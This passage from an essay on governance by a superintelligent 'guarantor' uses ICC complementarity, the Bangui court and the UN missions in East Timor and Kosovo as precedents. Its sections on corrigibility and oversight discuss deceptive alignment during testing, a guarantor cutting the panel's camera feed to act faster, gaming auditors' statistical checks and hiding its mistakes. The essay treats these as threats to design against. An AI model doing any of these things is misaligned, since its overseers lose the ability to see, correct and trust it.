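- **Accountability:** whether it must explain itself and face consequences.
- **Corrigibility:** whether people can correct it or shut it down.
- **Non-domination:** whether people can effectively contest its power.
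- **Subsidiarity:** whether it acts only where lower institutions can't.
- **Institutional resilience:** whether the wider system survives if it breaks down.

Rost finds structural failures on four of them, meaning failures that remain however people build the system. The system fails on legitimacy because citizens can't judge reasons that no human mind can follow. It fails on non-domination because a superintelligence would have uncontrolled power to interfere with everyone, and the philosopher Philip Pettit holds that being subject to such power makes a person unfree even if it is never used. The limits that subsidiarity requires would erode as legislatures hand over more tasks, crises lead to exceptions and disputes arise over unclear boundaries. Finally, a single AI at the top would be a single point of failure.

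Rost thinks better design could address the last two, through limits that independent reviewers enforce and several AI systems that check one another. The problems with legitimacy and non-domination would need new political theory. Accountability and corrigibility depend on technical progress, such as better ways to inspect an AI's reasoning. In reaching these conclusions, Rost assumes that the AI is at least trying to carry out its mandate.

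Rost's most original claim is that under a superintelligence, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would all fail together, because each depends on people being able to evaluate the AI. With human institutions, one check can fail while others hold. A central bank's reasoning may be hard to follow, but legislators can still see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governor and appoint someone else. Adding another committee to oversee a superintelligence would not help if the committee's members couldn't evaluate the AI either.

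### Can people check a finding they could not have produced?

People can check much of the guarantor's finding. The guarantor might have combined millions of messages, the officers' school records and the sound of their voices to predict on Monday that the police would stop at the bridge, which no person could do. But by Tuesday noon anyone can see that the bridge is empty, read the messages in which officers refuse to cross it, and ask those officers whether they wrote them. Similarly, the appeals judges in Illinois could tell that a centre was open, though they could not have run an immigration operation.

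People are much worse at noticing what the guarantor leaves out. It might show the panel forty messages from officers who refuse to march and omit two hundred from officers who are willing. The province can help, because it has its own records and a strong reason to produce them. The separate AI could also argue the province's case, using all of the guarantor's raw evidence.

The forecast is the hardest part to check. Suppose the guarantor is 95% sure that the police will fail, mostly because of patterns it can't explain, and the evidence it can show people supports only 60%. If the threshold is 80%, the mandate could forbid a finding until the explainable evidence reaches that level. The guarantor would then lose some of its advantage, as Rost predicts, and miss some real failures. That loss seems acceptable as long as the hold keeps the villagers safe.

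People can also look for patterns across many findings, as Sawant did when he observed that opposition governments had suffered nearly all the takeovers. Suppose 40 of 100 domains have publicly opposed expanding the guarantor's powers, and it makes 20 findings of failure. If opposition made no difference, about eight of the findings would concern opponents. The chance of 16 or more would be about 1 in 3,000, which an auditor could calculate without understanding the individual findings.

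Such a pattern would not prove bias, because badly run provinces may both fail more often and dislike the guarantor more. A very capable guarantor could also learn which patterns auditors look for and avoid them. Rost similarly argues that the AI could predict and shape performance measures.

The claim that the checks fail together is therefore too strong for a narrow finding about police and a bridge, but much more convincing for a finding about a novel virus that only a few people understand. Even then, the panel holding the second key can limit the guarantor's power by refusing to approve a finding it can't follow. However, if the panel refused everything it didn't understand, some of the people it was meant to protect would die.

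None of this answers the objection about domination. The panel can find an error and refuse approval, but the guarantor may still be able to act. The double key restrains the guarantor only if it keeps to its mandate or cannot act without the panel's approval. Engineers could build its machines to require a code that only the panel has, but Rost notes that nobody has demonstrated a technical constraint that would restrain a superintelligence.

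### Would a guarantor keep to its mandate?

Rost calls corrigibility both the most important requirement and the most paradoxical, because the AI would have to accept limits that it could overcome. The AI might really value accepting them, but ensuring that is the alignment problem again. A technical constraint such as the panel's code might restrain the AI. The AI might also be too weak to escape, but then it would not be a superintelligence. Rost also leaves open the possibility that the AI concludes by its own reasoning that it can govern well only if people trust it.

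Rost uses the Roman dictator as a historical example of someone who gave power back. In an emergency the Senate could give one man full authority for up to six months to preserve the constitution, not change it. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. But he lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he stayed. Modern emergency powers have tended to expand when such pressures weakened, and a guarantor might not face them at all.

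Testing the guarantor beforehand would help only partly. The safety research that Rost draws on describes "deceptive alignment", in which a model seems to share people's goals during evaluation but pursues different ones once it is in use. Inspecting the model's internals can't yet replace testing because, according to Rost, current methods can identify individual features in deployed models but can't explain the models' decisions.

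A guarantor could also exceed its mandate without deceiving anyone or wanting power. If it were told to protect the villages and the panel's questions were delaying a rescue, it might conclude that it was allowed to cut the panel's video feed. That would remove the evidence people need to judge it.

The mandate should therefore list the guarantor's permissions and state that no instruction, however urgent, implies an additional permission. The guarantor should never be allowed to change the panel's cameras, the separate AI or the record of past findings, even with a valid finding of failure. People should run those systems on equipment the guarantor can't reach, and test this before giving it control of anything that could disarm a militia. If the guarantor disables a camera during such a test, they should withhold its authority to act, even if it has a good explanation.

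## Help before substitution, limits on the response, and handing power back

Suppose the panel approves the finding that the province's police cannot protect the two villages. The guarantor still has to choose a response. It could disarm the militia itself, or it could help the police do so by flying officers who are willing to fight to the other side of the river and leaving the rest to the police chief. International lawyers call the second option positive complementarity, meaning that a higher body helps a lower one do its own work.

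In *Positive Complementarity*, an International Law Association committee deliberately examined what obstructs national prosecutions before asking whether help could remove the obstacles. A guarantor should work in the same order, since giving a police chief helicopters won't help if the officers refuse to board them.

### Two tracks at the ICC

In its 2024 policy, the ICC Office of the Prosecutor commits to helping national authorities while continuing its own investigations. "If States step up, the Office will step out", it promises, and if they don't, it will go ahead. It signed a cooperation agreement with Venezuela in November 2021, just as it opened an investigation there, and then kept arguing before the judges that the investigation should continue.

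The help can include evidence, forensic experts and joint investigations. The Office joined a team investigating crimes against migrants in Libya, and the team's work led to arrests and to extraditions to Italy and the Netherlands. But the Rome Statute permits such help without requiring it, so a state has no right to it. The Office must also be cautious about assisting trials that may breach due process, and it admits that it has no ready partner in some countries.

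Colombia is the Office's main success. The Prosecutor began examining crimes from its civil war in 2004. The 2016 peace agreement with the FARC rebels created the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a tribunal that reduces the sentences of people who testify about their part in atrocities. Those who refuse face an ordinary trial and up to 20 years in prison. In October 2021 the Prosecutor decided that Colombia was no longer inactive, unwilling or unable, and closed the examination. The government signed an agreement in which it undertook to:

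- preserve the legal framework for these proceedings
- support the institutions that carry them out
- fund those institutions properly
- protect their independence
- keep judges, prosecutors and participants safe
- make sure that the state bodies involved cooperate

The agreement also describes what might lead the Prosecutor to reconsider, such as major obstruction of the tribunals or a change to the peace agreement's judicial scheme that could delay genuine proceedings. A guarantor could leave a province on similar terms, so that both sides know what would bring it back. The weak point is that words such as "major" leave the Prosecutor to judge whether Colombia has kept its side of the agreement.

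Guinea shows how little such an agreement can guarantee. In September 2022 the country opened a trial over a 2009 massacre in which soldiers killed more than 150 people at a stadium. The Prosecutor closed the examination and signed a similar agreement. In July 2024 the court convicted the former military ruler, Moussa Dadis Camara, of crimes against humanity. Eight months later Guinea's president pardoned him on health grounds, and although the Prosecutor can reopen an examination, doing so would not undo the pardon.

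### The mixed court in Bangui

International help to the Special Criminal Court in Bangui goes beyond advice and evidence, because foreign judges and prosecutors work inside this national court. By law, each investigating chamber has one international judge and one Central African judge. The ICC has let the court's staff inspect ICC evidence and has sent forensic experts to work with the national authorities.

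By April 2026 the court in Bangui had finished three trials and convicted 19 people, according to JusticeInfo's *CPS, the other “headless” court* (2026). The ICC had convicted two people in the same country. The comparison makes the Bangui court look a little better than it should, since the people it convicted were low- and mid-ranking militiamen and ten of them were absent from their trials. But the court worked with about $7 million a year, half of what it needed, while the ICC's budget for all its work was nearly €200 million.

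The court has found staffing as difficult as funding. The law provides for three trial chambers, but the court has only one. When its president asked for a second, the UN mission and the justice ministry told him there was no money. JusticeInfo reported in 2025 that recruiting an international judge can take a year or two, and for a time one international judge had to cover all three investigating chambers. The chief prosecutor had been away from Bangui for a year when he died in March 2026, and nobody was recruiting a successor. In February, MINUSCA's *Verbatim de la conférence de presse* (2026), a transcript from the UN mission, had reported that funding was guaranteed only until 30 June.

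Donors want the court to close at the end of 2028. Its president says trying all the waiting cases by then is "practically impossible".

Foreign help can give a country a working court, but it cannot make a government surrender one of its own members. Hassan Bouba, a suspect in an attack that killed 112 people at a site for the displaced, "escaped" from prison in November 2021, as JusticeInfo puts it, and went back to his job as a government minister.

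### Does oversight change what governments do?

Positive complementarity rests on the hope that governments will do more when someone is watching. Dancy and Montal (2017) tested this in *Unintended Positive Complementarity* with data on African countries. They counted prosecutions of state agents, such as police and soldiers, for human rights violations. An event-count model showed more of these prosecutions where the ICC had opened an investigation. The result changed little when they started the data in 1999 or included the rest of the world.

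They explain it as a "willingness game". A government under investigation wants to look willing to prosecute, so blocking cases at home does it more harm. Lawyers and human rights groups see the opportunity and file more cases. In Uganda, for example, a legal aid organisation reported more cases after the ICC began investigating.

The study has two limits. The ICC investigates countries in crisis, and a crisis can lead to prosecutions for reasons other than the investigation, such as a change of government. The count is also a poor measure of the quality of prosecutions. It included the Libyan trial of Al-Senussi, which the UN found unfair, and Dancy and Montal would have removed that trial only if Libya had executed the defendants.

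Bates (2025), in *Threats and Commitments*, examined 832 peace agreements on civil conflicts between 2002 and 2019 and found that only 39 committed the parties to domestic trials or ruled out amnesties for the worst crimes. The odds of such a commitment were about seven times higher when the ICC was involved. If 2% of agreements would contain one without ICC involvement, sevenfold odds raise that to about 12.5%. A member of the Colombian government's team told Bates that "you walk straighter" with the ICC watching.

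When Bates left Colombia out of the analysis, the effect of examinations and early investigations was no longer statistically significant, but the effect of arrest warrants and trials remained. Dancy and Montal also expected full investigations to matter more than preliminary examinations. So governments may respond more to a body that has begun to act than to one that might act. Sudan agreed to a special court for Darfur only after the ICC had issued a warrant for its president, and then held few serious trials.

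Oversight can also make national institutions more timid. Shereshevsky (2020), in *The Unintended Negative Effect of Positive Complementarity*, argues that the prospect of ICC action discourages national judges from intervening in cases about how their army fights, using the example of Israel's Supreme Court, which became more deferential in such cases. Judges have a reason to hold back, because a national ruling that a military policy is illegal could help an ICC prosecutor. But one court's change of attitude can have many causes. The prospect of ICC action can also protect judges. Zvobgo and Chaudoin recall that some Israelis opposed weakening the Supreme Court because doing so would leave the country more exposed to the ICC.

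Judges in the province might stop criticising the police if the guarantor used their criticism as evidence that institutions had failed. The guarantor should therefore normally treat a ruling against the police as a sign that the province's institutions work.

Public reporting puts pressure on governments and takes few resources, but the ICC now uses it less. The Prosecutor's office used to publish detailed assessments of each country under examination. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), these pressed governments to act and gave local groups material for their campaigns. The office replaced them with general annual reports after 2021, and 42 organisations asked it to bring them back. Even detailed reports had limits. Human Rights Watch studied Colombia, Georgia, Guinea and the United Kingdom and found that a lack of political will was a major obstacle in all four and that, for the most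 part, only Colombia had carried out relevant prosecutions.

### When help is available on request

The ICC has few experts to send and no police. A guarantor could supply transport, evidence, protective suits or bodyguards for witnesses within hours, so it could resolve most cases of inability without taking over. It would then substitute for a government mainly when that government is unwilling to act or an emergency leaves no time to help first.

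Some invented figures illustrate how much help could matter. Suppose 100 provinces would fail to stop a militia without help: 60 because they lack equipment, officers or information, 25 because they lack time, and 15 because they are unwilling. If help allows 54 of the 60 and 10 of the 25 to succeed, 36 provinces still fail, 30 of them because they lack time or are unwilling.

The mandate should therefore define a province as unable only if it would fail even with the help on offer. The guarantor also has to make a real offer. If it withheld its helicopters and then found the police unable to cross the river, it would have caused the failure itself.

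Help can't work if the government has collapsed and nobody is left to receive it, and giving better weapons to police who are likely to shoot prisoners will make things worse. A refusal doesn't prove that a governor is unwilling to act, because he may have a sound plan and good reasons to keep the guarantor out of his police radio network. The guarantor should judge the plan on its merits and count the refusal against him only if the plan is failing.

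A province that depends on this help can still be self-governing. Iceland has no army and relies on allies for its defence, but it makes its own laws and could look for other allies. A province is in a worse position if the guarantor is its only possible supplier and can refuse. In Bangui, outsiders set the court's budget and so largely decided how many cases it could hear, though they never told the judges whom to convict.

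A guarantor could steer a province in the same way, by sending helicopters quickly to governors it liked. Provinces should therefore have a right to help on published terms, with no conditions beyond preventing atrocities. They should also receive the raw evidence, since a police chief who sees only the guarantor's summary will tend to choose what the guarantor would have chosen. These rules reduce the problem, but a government that depends on one helper to protect its people has still lost some independence.

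The province's own capacity will probably decay if the guarantor's help always replaces the same work. Suppose the police could handle 80% of militia attacks alone, and each year of relying on the guarantor reduces their remaining ability by a tenth. After ten years they could handle about 28%. Some help leaves the province with something lasting, such as trained investigators or working radios, while a live feed of the militia's position ends when the guarantor switches it off. The guarantor should prefer lasting help when there is time for it.

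The guarantor should also test how the police perform without its help, in regular exercises with its feeds switched off. It should not withhold help during a real massacre to make the police more self-reliant, because the villagers would suffer for it. Exercises are an imperfect substitute, since officers who retake an empty bridge in every exercise may still not do so under fire.

### A ladder of responses

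The guarantor's possible responses range from a warning to full substitution. Each response should have its own conditions, so that evidence good enough for a warning isn't automatically good enough for full substitution.

| Step | What the guarantor does | What it needs first | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tells the domain who is in danger, from whom and by when | Credible evidence of a harm within its mandate | Threaten action over anything else |
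| Assistance | Supplies information, transport, equipment or experts | The domain's request or consent | Give orders, or equip units likely to commit atrocities |
| Hold | Keeps attackers away from their victims while the domain acts | Imminent, irreversible harm that the domain can't stop in time | Destroy what it could disable, or stay past the end date without a finding |
| Partial substitution | Does one task the domain can't do, such as taking the bridge | An approved finding of failure on that task | Take over tasks the domain can still do |
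| Full substitution | Does everything needed to stop the harm | An approved finding that covers every task, with reasons why less would not work | Pass laws, try suspects or settle the political dispute |

The guarantor should use the lowest step likely to work, but it needn't try each one in turn. If the governor is directing the killers, helping his police would be absurd. The guarantor can instead help a willing mayor or court, or ask the panel for a finding of unwillingness.

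The guarantor should also return to a less intrusive response as soon as it can. Once it has taken the bridge, the police may be able to guard the villages, and if so, it should go back to lending them trucks.

### Keeping to the matter in the finding

Each finding should name the harm, the people at risk, the area and the tasks the guarantor may take over. The guarantor will also have to take some steps outside those tasks, such as closing a road while it removes the militia's weapons. A workable test is whether it would need the step if the named harm were the only thing wrong in the province. Under that test, the guarantor may close the road but may not replace the governor for being corrupt.

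If the guarantor finds tax records in the militia's headquarters that incriminate a minister, it should give them to the province's prosecutor and do nothing more. If the fighters flee into a neighbouring province, the guarantor should separately notify that province's government and give it a chance to arrest them. It can hold the fighters in the meantime if they are about to attack someone there. The guarantor should hand captured fighters to the provincial police. If the police are likely to kill them, it can guard them until another court will take them, but it should not try them itself.

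Under strict limits, the guarantor may stop a massacre but leave in place the land dispute that caused it, and the killing may start again. But if every finding also covered the causes of violence, the guarantor could end up running land policy, schools and elections. It can offer mediators, whom the province may refuse.

### How power returns

In October 1999 the UN Security Council gave a UN mission all legislative and executive authority in East Timor. Around the time of a vote for independence, militias backed by Indonesia's army had killed more than a thousand people and burned much of the territory. The mission had an expiry date, which the Council extended. East Timor became independent in May 2002, but the UN kept responsibility for policing and defence until May 2004.

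Two years later, East Timor's police and army were shooting at each other. Dozens of people died and about 150,000 fled their homes. The government asked Australia and other countries for troops, and UN police took over law enforcement again.

The UN returned policing much more carefully the second time, handing over one district or unit at a time from May 2009 to March 2011. Each had to meet agreed criteria, including certification of at least 80% of eligible officers, basic equipment and the ability to handle local security. The mission left at the end of 2012, and the country has had no comparable breakdown since. The slower handover may not be the main reason, because the political crisis had also eased, but it let the UN find problems in one district before handing over the next.

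The UN administration of Kosovo also began in 1999 but had a different rule for ending. It would continue after its first year unless the Security Council decided otherwise. Since any permanent member could block that decision, the mission was still in place more than fifteen years after Kosovo declared independence.

A guarantor would need an expiry date even more than a UN mission does, because it might never run short of money or tire of the work, and so might face no pressure to leave. The UN mission in the Central African Republic plans to transfer its tasks gradually, at a pace "commensurate with the capacity of national institutions", according to a United Nations record of a Security Council meeting. Cash shortages have already reduced the reach of its projects against community violence (United Nations, 2026).

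In the province, the finding lapses on Friday unless the guarantor renews it with fresh evidence. The province should not have to prove that it has recovered, because while the guarantor guards the villages, the police have few chances to show what they can do. The guarantor should therefore give tasks back early. If the police hold the bridge on Thursday, that is good evidence about whether they can guard the villages on Friday.

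The governor should also be able to challenge the finding before it expires. At the ICC, a state may normally challenge a case only once, although the Prosecutor promises to seek a review if circumstances change. That limit stops governments from delaying trials, but a challenge to the guarantor doesn't have to interrupt the villages' protection. The panel can therefore hear a new challenge whenever the province has new facts, such as a new police commander, and rule the same day.

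Leaving is less risky for a guarantor than for the UN, which needed months to rebuild its police force in East Timor. A guarantor that can return within an hour can leave while some doubt remains. But if the militia is camped outside the villages, it should stay until that doubt is resolved, since an hour is long enough to kill many people.

### Repairing a wrongful finding

Suppose reviewers discover a month later that the messages in which officers refused to cross the bridge were forgeries, and that the police would have retaken it by evening. In its 1928 judgment on the Chorzów factory, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that reparation must, as far as possible, wipe out the consequences of an illegal act. For the province, that would mean several things:

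- The guarantor returns any remaining control at once, with a short hold if people are still in danger.
- It restores or pays for what it damaged, and compensates people it injured and the families of anyone it killed.
- It publishes the correction as widely as the finding and tells the police officers whom the finding blamed.
- It removes the finding from the records it uses to estimate how often this province, and others like it, will fail.

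Without that last correction, one false finding would make another more likely. Some losses cannot be repaired. If voters removed the governor because of the finding, nobody can rerun the election fairly a year later. The *Bommai* judgment similarly came too late to restore Bommai's government.

Compensation may not make the guarantor more careful, because a very capable AI could easily afford it. Reducing its authority is more useful, for example by requiring the separate AI to agree to any new hold until reviewers have found and fixed the cause of the error. But if the guarantor lost some of its powers every time it admitted a mistake, it would have a reason to hide mistakes or avoid making findings at all. It should therefore lose less authority when it reports the error itself, and it should also face consequences for missing failures.
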